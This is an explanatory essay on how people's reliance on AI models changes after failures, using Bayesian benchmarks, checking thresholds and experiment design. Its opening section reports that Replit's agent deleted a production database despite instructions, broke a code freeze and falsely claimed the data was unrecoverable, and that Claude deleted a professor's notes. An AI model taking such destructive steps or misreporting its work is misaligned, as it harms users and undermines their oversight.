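# Why seeing an AI model fail often does not reduce reliance on it, and how evaluations could change that

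## What trust, reliance and a model failure are

Engineers and psychologists have long studied how people's use of a machine changes after they see it make an error. They began with autopilots and factory controllers, moved on to statistical forecasts, and now study chatbots and AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task by itself, step by step). The question matters for safety because a human check is often the last chance to catch a wrong output before it has consequences.

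In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held 1,206 records on executives according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, and then produced messages saying, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. "I will never trust Replit again," he wrote, as quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. The next day he found that the restore function did work, and he went back to building with the same agent, "albeit with less enthusiasm", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

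Replit had not yet announced any fix. A day later the agent broke another code freeze (an instruction to leave the code alone), and Lemkin carried on again. He tried a rival product on 21 July, and on 22 July he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted" and that he was no longer a fan of the company. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that his first reason for staying with the app was "I Know It." According to SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team*, more than ten apps were in live use after 125 days of this kind of work.

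It isn't clear that Lemkin was wrong to keep using Replit. The data came back, Replit soon began to separate test databases from live ones, and switching would have meant learning a new tool with its own failures. We therefore can't conclude much from a story like his. The questions are how much a failure should reduce a person's use of a model, how much it actually does, and what the designer of an evaluation could do about any difference. In particular, we need to test the claim that a good record increases people's reliance on a model but a bad one doesn't reduce it.

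### Trust, belief about accuracy and reliance

Lemkin's trust collapsed but his use continued, which is possible because trust and use are different things. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work still draws on, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. A belief about accuracy is narrower. It is a person's stated probability that the model's next answer will be right.

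Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a model by accepting its answer, delegating a task to it, or leaving its work unchecked. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but circumstances can prevent the person from doing it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a model more than they trust it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, cutting workload and exploring what a system can do among the reasons besides trust that people rely on it. Lemkin's familiarity with the app is another such reason.

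Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and point out that counting how often people agree with a model does not distinguish the two. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate model will score well without judging any of them.

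Suppose a clerk has a model label 20 invoices a day. Checking a label takes her two minutes, and fixing a wrong one later takes ten. She expects about one label in 20 to be wrong, so she checks none of them. Then the model makes an embarrassing mistake on a large account. Her trust rating drops from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, and she now expects three wrong labels in 20. Checking all 20 would take 40 minutes a day, while fixing three errors would take 30, so she is right to keep checking none.

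An evaluator who asked the clerk for a rating would report that the failure had a large effect, while one who watched her work would report no effect, and both would be correct. "Over-reliance" describes an outcome and need not be a criticism of the person. The clerk over-relies on about three invoices a day, because she accepts their wrong labels, but she has no better policy unless she can tell which three to check. Much of the practical problem is knowing which labels to check. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely a person's trust tracks particular functions of a machine instead of the machine as a whole. If the clerk learned that most errors occur on foreign invoices, she could check those and skip the rest, and her overall trust would not have to change.

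### What counts as a failure, and how it reaches the user

A model failure is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task. This standard is easy to apply to a forecast or an invoice label. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion, and then somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Failures can also be hard to count. Lemkin's bad week included a deleted database, invented test data and a false statement about recovery, which could be counted as one failure or three. Anyone comparing a person's reaction with the model's error rate has to settle both questions beforehand.

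A failure can change a person's behaviour only if the person learns of it. Users may detect the error themselves, as Lemkin did when he opened his app and suspected that his database was gone. This requires being able to recognise a wrong answer, and the people who can are often those who needed the model least. Feedback may also come from outside the conversation, such as when code crashes, a customer complains or the true figure becomes known. Lemkin learned that the agent's statement about recovery was false when he tried the restore function and it worked.

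Many more people learn of a failure from a report about someone else's case. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said publicly that he had asked Anthropic's model Claude to renumber some pages and that it had deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox and offered the story as a public service announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A reader of such a story learns that this kind of failure can happen, but not how many other people had their pages renumbered that week without incident, and so has little basis for estimating how often it happens.

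The remaining way is a staged demonstration, in which an evaluator or employer deliberately shows users a model's errors and identifies them as errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 577 American adults. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the ten to go wrong. Afterwards people bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, and those who had seen more errors bid less. Unlike ordinary use, staging lets the evaluator control the number and kind of errors and be sure that the user noticed them.

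### From misuse of automation to algorithm aversion

Systematic research on over-reliance began with machines much simpler than AI models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse as neglect of automation that would have helped. They listed trust, workload and risk among the influences on use, and warned that individuals differ so much that anyone's use is hard to predict. Lee and See collected examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have done the job better.

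This literature treated the two errors as roughly equal dangers, but the best-known experiments on what people do after a machine makes a mistake found disuse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model forecast the same results from the same data. Participants were first divided into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus on ten new students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

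Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The same thing happened when the task was ranking US states by airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice the size of the model's, and when the human alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's record and the human one saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

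In the first study, people who had watched only the model also had less confidence in it than the control group did (2.49 against 3.04 on a five-point scale). The drop in self-confidence was much smaller among people who had watched only their own forecasts go wrong (2.47 against 2.70 in the control group, a gap that chance could explain). Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people abandon an algorithm faster than a human who makes the same mistake. The choices are stronger evidence for this than the ratings, because people rated their confidence after placing their bets and may have been justifying those bets.

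This appears to contradict the claim that people ignore a model's bad record. People seem to have done the reverse, penalizing a model for its errors even though its record beat the human alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, reported a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. Before weighing such results against each other, it helps to ask what "ignoring" a record would mean, because it can only be judged against a comparison, and researchers have used different ones.

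### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

A response is asymmetric when good news and bad news about a model do not affect people equally. One way to check is to compare people who saw the model's record with people who saw none. If a good record raises reliance well above the no-record group's level and a bad record leaves it near that level, then by this measure people respond to good records and ignore bad ones. Another way is to follow one person through a sequence of successes and failures and compare the change after a single success with the change after a single failure. A third is to compare the change with what the evidence warrants, given what the person believed at the start.

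These can lead to different conclusions about the same person. For example, a user might start out believing that a model is right 90% of the time. Each success raises her estimate by half a percentage point, and each failure lowers it by one and a half. After nine right answers and one wrong one, her estimate is 93%.

Suppose a user expects a model to be right 90% of the time, then sees it get nine answers right and one wrong. The failure changes her estimate three times as much as each success does, so she looks harsh if we compare her responses to single outcomes. But she ends up more confident than she began, so she looks lenient next to a similar user who saw no record and still believes 90%. The record matched her expectation and gave her no reason to change her estimate. For someone who starts at 90%, a failure is much more surprising than a success, and the standard rule for revising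 a probability from a count of outcomes gives it nine times the weight. By that rule, the one failure should have lowered her estimate by four and a half percentage points and cancelled the nine successes, but she gave it only three times the weight of a success.

The 2015 experiments compared people who saw a record of forecasts with people who saw none. They don't isolate the effect of a single error, because those who saw a record saw a whole run of forecasts before choosing, and the model made errors in every study. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but its forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. Anyone who had expected better had good reason to lose confidence in it. The record still didn't justify betting on the human forecasts, which came that close about one time in seven.

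So the finding and the claim can both be true. People may drop a model that does worse than they expected when an alternative is available, but lower their reliance too little when a model they already use every day fails. Only the comparison with what the evidence warrants can show that anyone is making an error. It is also the hardest of the three comparisons, because the evaluator has to know what each person believed beforehand and how firmly.

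## Work out how far a failure should lower reliance

Whether a person responds too weakly to a failure depends on how accurate she expected the model to be and on how much evidence stood behind that expectation. Let p, the prior mean, be the accuracy she expects, and let S, the prior strength, be the number of past answers that her expectation is worth. A user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 holds her belief as firmly as if it rested on ten answers, nine right and one wrong. New answers simply join the count. After c more successes and f more failures, her belief that the next answer will be right should be

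(Sp + c) / (S + c + f)

Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial rule. It follows from Bayes' theorem when each answer is either right or wrong and the starting belief is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over accuracies between 0 and 1. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use it in *The Belief Update Gate* as the benchmark for how 240 people changed their beliefs about a simulated AI assistant. For the user above, Sp is 9. One success raises her belief to 10/11, or 0.909, and one failure lowers it to 9/11, or 0.818.

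The failure lowers her estimate nine times as much as the success raises it. In general, a success raises the belief by (1-p)/(S+1) and a failure lowers it by p/(S+1), so a failure should count p/(1-p) times as much as a success, whatever S is. The ratio is nine at p = 0.9, about 32 at 0.97 and 99 at 0.99. At 0.5 the two changes are equal, and below 0.5, where a person expects the model to be wrong more often than right, a success should change the belief more than a failure.

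None of this depends on the Beta distribution. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the underlying fact that a Bayesian's belief after new evidence must on average equal her belief before it. If she expected the next answer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. She expects a success with probability p and a failure with probability 1-p, so her average estimate stays the same only if p times the rise after a success equals (1-p) times the fall after a failure. This assumes only that she considers the next two answers equally likely to be right.

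If an experiment finds that one failure lowers people's belief by exactly as much as one success raises it, and those people started at 0.9, they are giving failures far too little weight, even though the equal changes look even-handed. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) provides a way to quantify this underweighting. It also models trust in a robot as a Beta distribution, but it gives successes and failures separate weights, where the benchmark would count each as one. Under that model, a user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 who counts a success in full, and whose belief moves equally far after a failure, is treating the failure as about a tenth of an observation.

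### Find out how firmly the person believed it

Prior strength greatly affects the size of each step but not the ratio. All four users below start at 0.9.

| Prior strength S | Belief after one success | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.882 |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.896 |

The same failure justifies a drop of 30 percentage points in one person and less than half a point in another, so an evaluator who doesn't know S can't tell whether a small drop is too small.

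A simple way to measure the strength of a person's prior, S, is to ask what she would believe after one failure. If she starts at p and says she would believe q, then S = q/(p-q). From a start of 0.9, an answer of 0.82 implies a prior strength of about 10, 0.85 implies 17, and 0.6 implies 2. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people this before each task in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the experiment that supplied the data for *The Belief Update Gate*. They asked people to "Imagine the AI's next answer is incorrect" and then give the AI's chance of being correct on the following trial. They also asked a matching question about a correct answer.

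For a model that people expect to do well, the failure question is much better than the success question. A user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 should move less than one point after a success. If she rounds to a whole percentage, she will answer 91, which implies a prior strength of 9, or 90, which implies an infinite one. After a failure she should move to 81.8, and rounding that to 81 or 82 barely changes the implied strength. The success question is still worth asking as a check, because the fall after a failure should be p/(1-p) times the rise after a success. If the ratio is far from that, no value of S describes the person.

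Statisticians have long used the same method, which I. J. Good named the "device of imaginary results". *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* simulated respondents who make mistakes, and found a method built on Good's device less sensitive to those mistakes than an older method. With real respondents, Biswas and colleagues got a usable S from only 440 of 720 combinations of a person and a task. They assigned a fallback value of 10 to another 216 and dropped the remaining 64. Repeating the analysis with other fallback values is a sensible precaution, which they took. Their estimate that people update at about half the Bayesian rate hardly changed with a fallback of 5 or 20.

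Taking S from the person herself raises a deeper problem. Someone who says that a failure would lower her estimate from 0.9 to 0.89 has a prior strength of 89, so she can nearly ignore failures and still meet the benchmark. The benchmark can only test whether she behaves as she said she would. The evaluator has to judge separately whether what she has actually seen amounts to 89 answers' worth of evidence, which five uses and a launch announcement do not.

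### Turn the belief into a decision

A user who becomes less confident in a model's output should change what she does only if her confidence falls below the point where checking is worthwhile. Let p be her probability that an output is correct, C the cost of checking it, and L the loss from an error that gets through. If a check catches every error, the expected loss from skipping it is (1-p) × L. She should accept the output unchecked as long as that is less than C, which means p is above 1 - C/L. Meteorologists have used the same comparison since the 1950s to decide when a forecast justifies protection against bad weather, and *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same cutoff for readers who can either verify a scientific paper or trust its author's reputation.

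Suppose a user has p = 0.97 and S = 10, and a check costs her $10. One failure lowers her p to about 0.88. If an error would cost $200, the threshold is 0.95, and she should start checking because her expected loss per unchecked output has risen from $6 to $24. If an error would cost $50, the threshold is 0.80, and she should still not check because her expected loss has risen from $1.50 to only $6. Her belief changes by the same amount in both cases, but an experiment that records only whether people check would show a strong response to failure in the first case and none in the second.

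Behaviour can also change abruptly, at a point an observer wouldn't expect. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. They show that workers whose abilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount can behave in completely different ways, because halfway policies are almost never best. Small differences in belief can have the same effect. With p = 0.97, S = 60 and $200 at stake, a first failure lowers p to 0.954 and should not change what a user does, while a second lowers it to 0.939 and should make her stop accepting outputs unchecked. Someone who watched only her behaviour might conclude that she had ignored the first failure and overreacted to the second.

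The threshold is lower in practice because checks miss some errors and the ones they catch still have to be fixed. Kuhle's version multiplies the loss by the share of errors that a check detects. Huang and colleagues also subtract the cost of redoing the work and allow for the chance that the worker gets it wrong. Say the $200 user catches 80% of errors, spends $50 redoing each one and succeeds three times in four. Catching an error is then worth $100 to her (three quarters of $200, less $50), checking a wrong output is worth $80 (80% of $100), and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.875. At 0.88, she is now right not to check. People who are poor at spotting a model's errors may therefore have good reason not to check its work after a failure, which is uncomfortable because the errors also hurt them most.

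The threshold also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can rationally stop checking even when this makes the institution worse off. If an error costs a company $200 but costs its employee only $50 in trouble and rework, the employee's threshold is 0.80 and the company's is 0.95. At a belief of 0.88, it is reasonable for her to skip the check, but the company would be better off if she made it. Showing her more failures would address this only indirectly, and changing who bears the loss might work better.

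A drop in accuracy matters more for agents because their errors compound. If each step succeeds independently, an agent finishes a ten-step task without an error 74% of the time when its accuracy per step is 97%, and 28% of the time when it is 88%. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates where a user should stop an agent to confirm its progress. In the best schedule, the user checks nearly every step when accuracy per step is 70% or below. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is enough.

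### When a flat response is right

Low stakes are the most obvious reason to keep relying on a model after a failure, and a long good record is another. With a threshold of 0.95 and a belief of 0.97, a prior strength of 48 is enough that one failure should not change the decision. A user with a prior strength of 200 should keep relying on the model through four failures in a row and start checking after the fifth. But the record has to consist of answers that somebody verified. A person who has accepted 200 outputs without checking them knows only that nobody complained, which may be very weak evidence if complaints are slow or rare. I suspect that much of people's confidence in familiar models is of this kind.

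A failure on an unrelated task should also leave the belief unchanged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats a model's reliability as varying across tasks, even ones that look similar. A surprise on one task shifts the user's belief about another in proportion to how closely she thinks the model's reliability on the two is related, and if she thinks there is no relation, her belief doesn't shift. A bad travel plan need not make anyone doubt the model's grammar corrections. Biswas and colleagues go further and treat a complete reset of belief between such tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict for a real model, since one training process produces all its abilities and a bad failure on one task is at least weak evidence about the others. The evaluator should decide how related the tasks are before seeing how people respond, because it is easy to explain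 away a result afterwards by saying the tasks were different.

A model's replacement is a weaker reason to dismiss its failures than it seems, because the new version can score higher overall and still fail on items that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this a negative flip. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted negative flips among Google's Gemini models when they judged how relevant documents were to search queries. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite misjudged 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had judged correctly. The figure was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

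An update makes the old record less informative, successes and failures alike. The natural adjustment is to keep p roughly where it was and reduce S. A user who cuts S from 100 to 20 after an update has good reason to give last month's failure little weight. But the new version's first failure should then lower her estimate from 0.9 to 0.857, whereas another failure by the old version would have lowered it only to 0.891. It is inconsistent to dismiss old errors because of the update but keep the old S when new errors arrive.

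Finally, the user may have nothing better to switch to. In the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, the model disappointed people, but their own forecasts were worse. If a user's estimate of how often a model is right has fallen to 88%, and her own work is right 80% of the time, she should keep using the model unless her own errors do much less harm. This justifies delegating to the model, but it doesn't justify skipping the check on its work. An evaluation that records only whether people still use the model can't distinguish those who check its work from those who don't.

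### What the rule leaves out

The Beta-Binomial rule treats each answer as separate evidence about one fixed accuracy, but failures often share a cause. Suppose a model misreads one supplier's invoice template and mislabels ten invoices. A user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 will drop to 0.45 if she counts ten failures and to 0.818 if she counts one. The 0.45 estimate is much too low for other suppliers, and both estimates are too high for this one, because its next invoice will almost certainly be mislabeled too. She needs one estimate for this supplier and another for the rest.

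Shared causes of error also make checks less reliable, particularly when the checker is another AI. Kuhle cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than you would expect from that model's accuracy.

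The rule also leaves out the value of learning. A person who abandons a model after a failure stops getting evidence about it, so she may never find out if a later version fixes the fault. Gans proves a version of this, showing that as long as users get feedback only on the tasks they delegate, improvements far from those tasks don't change what they do. Trying the model occasionally after a failure, and checking the result, can be worthwhile even when the user's current belief favors avoiding it.

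The rule's most serious omission is severity. It counts failures without weighing them, so severe failures need their own p, S and L. Suppose a user thinks an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting her data on any given task, with a prior strength of 1,000. The loss would be $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per task, and a safeguard that costs $10 per task isn't worth having. If the agent then deletes her data once, her estimate rises to about 1 in 900 and the expected loss to about $55, so she should start paying for the safeguard. But her belief about the agent's overall accuracy hardly changes, and an evaluator who asked only about that would see no reason for her to do anything differently.

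A clean record is weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. If a disaster occurs once in 1,000 tasks, about nine in ten users will complete their first 100 tasks without seeing one. Professional auditors face a related difficulty when they check a model's calibration, meaning whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that the number of examples they need grows at least with the inverse square of the model's error rate. By that scaling, verifying a model with a 1% error rate takes about 25 times as many examples as verifying one with a 5% error rate.

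## Set up a test of how far reliance actually falls

Usage logs are a poor guide to how far failures lower reliance. The people who use a model most also see the most failures, so frequent failure and heavy use can appear together in a log even if every failure makes people rely on the model less. An evaluator can remove this problem by randomly assigning people to see a good record of the model's performance, a bad one or none, then offering everyone the same new answers from the model and comparing how often each group relies on them.

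The no-record group is easy to leave out, but without it researchers can't tell whether seeing a record raised or lowered reliance. In the diagram experiment of Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen one error in ten bid an average of 27 cents to use the tool, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents. Because every participant saw a record, the bids don't show whether seeing five errors made people willing to pay less or seeing a nearly clean record made them willing to pay more.

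The evaluator also has to decide whether to tell people which of the model's answers were right. If people get no feedback and keep relying on the model, they may have discounted its failures or never noticed them. Feedback rules out the second explanation but makes the test less like ordinary use, so a full test also randomizes whether people get feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, first ran the two versions as separate experiments at different times, so differences between the participants could have explained the results. They then repeated the comparison with 420 students, assigning feedback at random. Feedback should stop once the final items begin, because each new result would add to the model's record. Anthis and colleagues hid the results of the paid tasks until the end for this reason.

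### Match the final items and count only disagreements

Jones and colleagues asked each participant 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. The first four discussions made up the model's track record, and the fifth was the test. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for both right and wrong answers.

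In their first experiment, people were 91% confident on average about the record questions but only 21% confident about the test question. When a model that had been wrong every time disagreed with them, 35% of people gave way on the fourth question and 61% on the fifth. More likely, people gave way because they had been unsure of their answer to begin with, not because their trust had recovered. In the fourth experiment, the researchers drew both kinds of question from the same pool, which brought average confidence to 89% and 90%.

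The items also have to match in how often the model is right, because people may accept a true claim more readily than a false one. In the fourth experiment, the choice of baseline affected whether the rise in reliance after a good record was statistically significant. The researchers had planned to compare reliance after a perfect record with reliance on the first question, when the model had no record yet. Reliance rose from 83% to 90%, which chance could explain. But the design had made the model right on three quarters of the first questions and only half of the final ones. When the researchers used only first questions from the group where the model was right half the time, the baseline dropped to 74% and the rise became significant (p = 0.041). Keeping all the first questions and adjusting for whether the model's claim was true gave a weaker result (p = 0.098).

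If a person already agrees with the model, accepting its answer doesn't show reliance, so the evaluator should count only the items on which they initially disagree. People therefore need to answer before they see the model's answer, then have a chance to revise. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It is best to collect all the initial answers before the record begins, as Jones and colleagues did, so that the record can't affect which items count as disagreements.

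Some people would change their answers even without good reason. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of these chance switches as (1 - c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence from 0 to 1. The rate therefore falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. In the first experiment, the chance rate was about 40% on the uncertain test questions, and the share of people who sided with a consistently wrong model was 61%, about 21 points higher.

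Disagreement trials sacrifice some realism. People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, and having to commit to one first may make them harder to sway.

### Choose what to measure

| Measure | What the evaluator records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Whether a person drops her answer for the model's | Reliance by people who had no answer |
| Delegation | Whether she hands the task to the model | Whether she checks the result |
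| Willingness to pay | The most she would pay to use the model | Why she values it at that price |
| Rate of checking | The share of outputs she verifies | Changes in belief too small to alter her decision |
| Stated belief | Her probability that the next answer is right | Whether she acts on it |
| Trust rating | How far she agrees that she trusts the model | What she does when a mistake would cost her |

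How often people delegate to a model depends on their confidence in themselves as well as in the model. Biswas and colleagues asked people in each round whether they wanted to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those more confident in themselves delegated less. If a hard task shakes a user's confidence in both the model and herself, she may delegate as often as before.

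Willingness to pay measures reliance more finely than a yes-or-no choice. Anthis and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person names the most she would pay to use the tool and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays it and uses the tool. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price, so she has no reason to understate it. Success earned 50 cents, so someone who cared only about average winnings would bid half a cent for each percentage point of chance she gave to succeeding. Average bids were 27 cents after a record of 90% and 21 cents after a record of 50%, which would imply beliefs of 54% and 42%. But people who dislike risk bid less, and participants had to write the prompts themselves, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own prompting.

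The procedure works only if the bids determine what people pay and receive. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people could bid up to $15 for access to the model whose text they preferred, but their bids had no such effect, so the paper treats them as hypothetical or only weakly incentivized.

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, reports that people who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more (a correlation of 0.43). But the study had three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, and the correlation was negative within each group, although in one of them this could be due to chance. The pooled figure would therefore mislead anyone trying to predict whether a person whose rating falls will rely on the AI less. The timing of a rating matters too. *Adjust for Trust*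 (2025) compares each decision to switch with the trust rating given just after the previous problem, because earlier studies had found that a general disposition to trust didn't predict reliance.

The most useful pair of measures for a safety evaluation is probably stated belief and the rate of checking, because belief can be compared with the Bayesian benchmark and checking catches errors. No measure in the table separates accepting right answers from accepting wrong ones unless the evaluator also scores each answer.

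### Define the rise and the fall

Let R be the share of final items on which a group relies on the model. Then

rise = R(good record) - R(no record)

fall = R(no record) - R(bad record)

Suppose users expect a model to be right 80% of the time. One group sees it get ten out of ten answers right, another sees it get two out of ten right, and a third sees no answers. The groups then rely on it 76%, 58% and 70% of the time, respectively. Compared with the third group, the good record raised reliance by 6 points and the bad record lowered it by 12. The good record was 20 points better than users expected, and the bad one was 60 points worse. Reliance therefore rose by 0.3 points for each point above expectations and fell by 0.2 for each point below. Relative to the evidence, users underreacted to the bad record, even though it changed their reliance twice as much as the good one did.

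Under the Beta-Binomial rule, a person who sees n answers should move her belief n/(S + n) of the way from the accuracy she expected to the accuracy she saw, where S is the strength of her prior. For records of equal length, the change in belief should therefore be proportional to the distance between those two accuracies, which is the reason for dividing by it. With S = 10 and ten answers, the fraction is one half, so her belief should rise from 80% to 90% after the perfect record and fall from 80% to 50% after the bad one. Dividing corrects changes in behaviour only roughly, because people may not change what they do until their belief crosses a threshold.

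An evaluator should find out what accuracy users expect before choosing which records to show them. If users expect 97%, even a perfect record is only three points better than expected, and dividing by a gap that small magnifies every chance error. A task on which users expect about 70% leaves room for records 25 points above and below that.

The rise and the fall are also both measured against the no-record group. If that group happens to rely on the model unusually often, the rise will come out too small and the fall too large, which looks like asymmetry. When the two records are equally far from expectations, putting half of all participants in the no-record group gives the most precise comparison of the rise with the fall. Even then, the test needs many participants. With 800 people, one final item each and reliance near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the fall and the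 rise is about seven percentage points.

### Leave room for reliance to move both ways

If 95% of people rely on a model before seeing any record, a good record can raise reliance by at most five percentage points, while a bad one can lower it by up to 95. This ceiling effect can make people look much more sensitive to failure than they are. The experiments of Jones and colleagues illustrate this. Their groups without feedback can roughly stand in for a no-record group, though those people had still talked to the model and may have noticed some of its errors.

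| Test question | Bad record | No feedback | Good record | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure of her answer | 61% | 89% | 95% | 28 points | 6 points |
| Person confident of her answer | 21% | 43% | 67% | 22 points | 24 points |

*Shares persuaded by the model, from Jones and colleagues. The no-feedback figures average the groups whose model had been right every time and wrong every time.*

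The fall is more than four times the rise on questions people were unsure of, and about equal to it on questions they were confident about. Each group had only about 35 to 60 people, so none of these figures is precise, but a ceiling would produce this contrast.

One common remedy is to compare log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share who rely to the share who don't. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On the unsure questions, it cuts the ratio of fall to rise from nearly five to about two, so the asymmetry shrinks but remains. The better remedy is to pick items on which about half of the no-record group relies on the model.

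Even the equal changes on the confident questions don't show that people responded equally strongly to good and bad records. If participants had expected the model to be right 80% of the time, a perfect record would have been 20 points above their expectations and a record with no right answers 80 points below. They would then have responded about four times as strongly to the good record per point of surprise. The experiments didn't measure what participants expected, so we can't tell from the data which record they responded to more strongly relative to their expectations.

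A floor has the opposite effect. If the stakes are so high that 90% of people already check every output, a bad record can reduce unchecked acceptance by at most 10 percentage points, while a good one can increase it by up to 90. An evaluator could easily conclude from such a task that people respond to good records and ignore bad ones.

### What 7,200 belief reports showed

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues illustrates the Bayesian comparison. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar questions, travel plans and questions about pictures, ten rounds of each, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to delegate, saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

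The finding that people update at about half the Bayesian rate comes from comparing how far each person's stated belief moved with how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule, given the strength of that person's prior. A slope of 1 would mean beliefs moved as far as the rule required. The slope was 0.52 among people whose answers gave a clean estimate of prior strength, and 0.47 under a looser standard.

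This is good evidence that stated beliefs moved too little, but it doesn't show whether people underreacted more to failures than to successes, because a single slope describes both responses. The experiment also can't be used to measure the rise after a good record and the fall after a bad one separately, because it had no group without a record, and the bad record was always paired with grammar and the good one with pictures.

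Beliefs also seemed to carry over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher a person's belief was at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next. Some of this may reflect temperament, since a person who is optimistic about AI will give high numbers on every task. When the researchers compared each person only with herself, the figure dropped to 0.4 points per ten, which chance could explain. That comparison probably understates the carryover, because each person moved between tasks only twice and an unusually high opening belief on one task tends to raise her closing belief on it.

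The random task order allows a cleaner comparison. Each ten points of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the opening belief in the next by about 0.9 points, so doing the picture questions just before, instead of grammar, would raise it by about five points. People therefore seem to carry some of their belief from one record to the next, which is a reason to show each participant only one.

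### Two thirds of the reports did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas and colleagues, August 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the belief reports didn't move at all after feedback. About another 9% moved by less than five points. The overall slope was 0.494, but among the 2,352 reports that moved it was 0.949, close to the full Bayesian rate.

The slope of 0.949 includes only the reports that moved, which means selecting on the change it is supposed to measure. It therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Suppose the rule requires a drop of four points after each of five failures. A user's belief drops by only two points each time, and she moves the slider only once her belief is ten points away from it. Her first four reports don't change, and her fifth drops by ten. Over the five rounds she has moved half as far as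 she should, but in the one round where her report changed, it fell two and a half times as far as the rule required. The researchers therefore treat the 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as a rate of learning.

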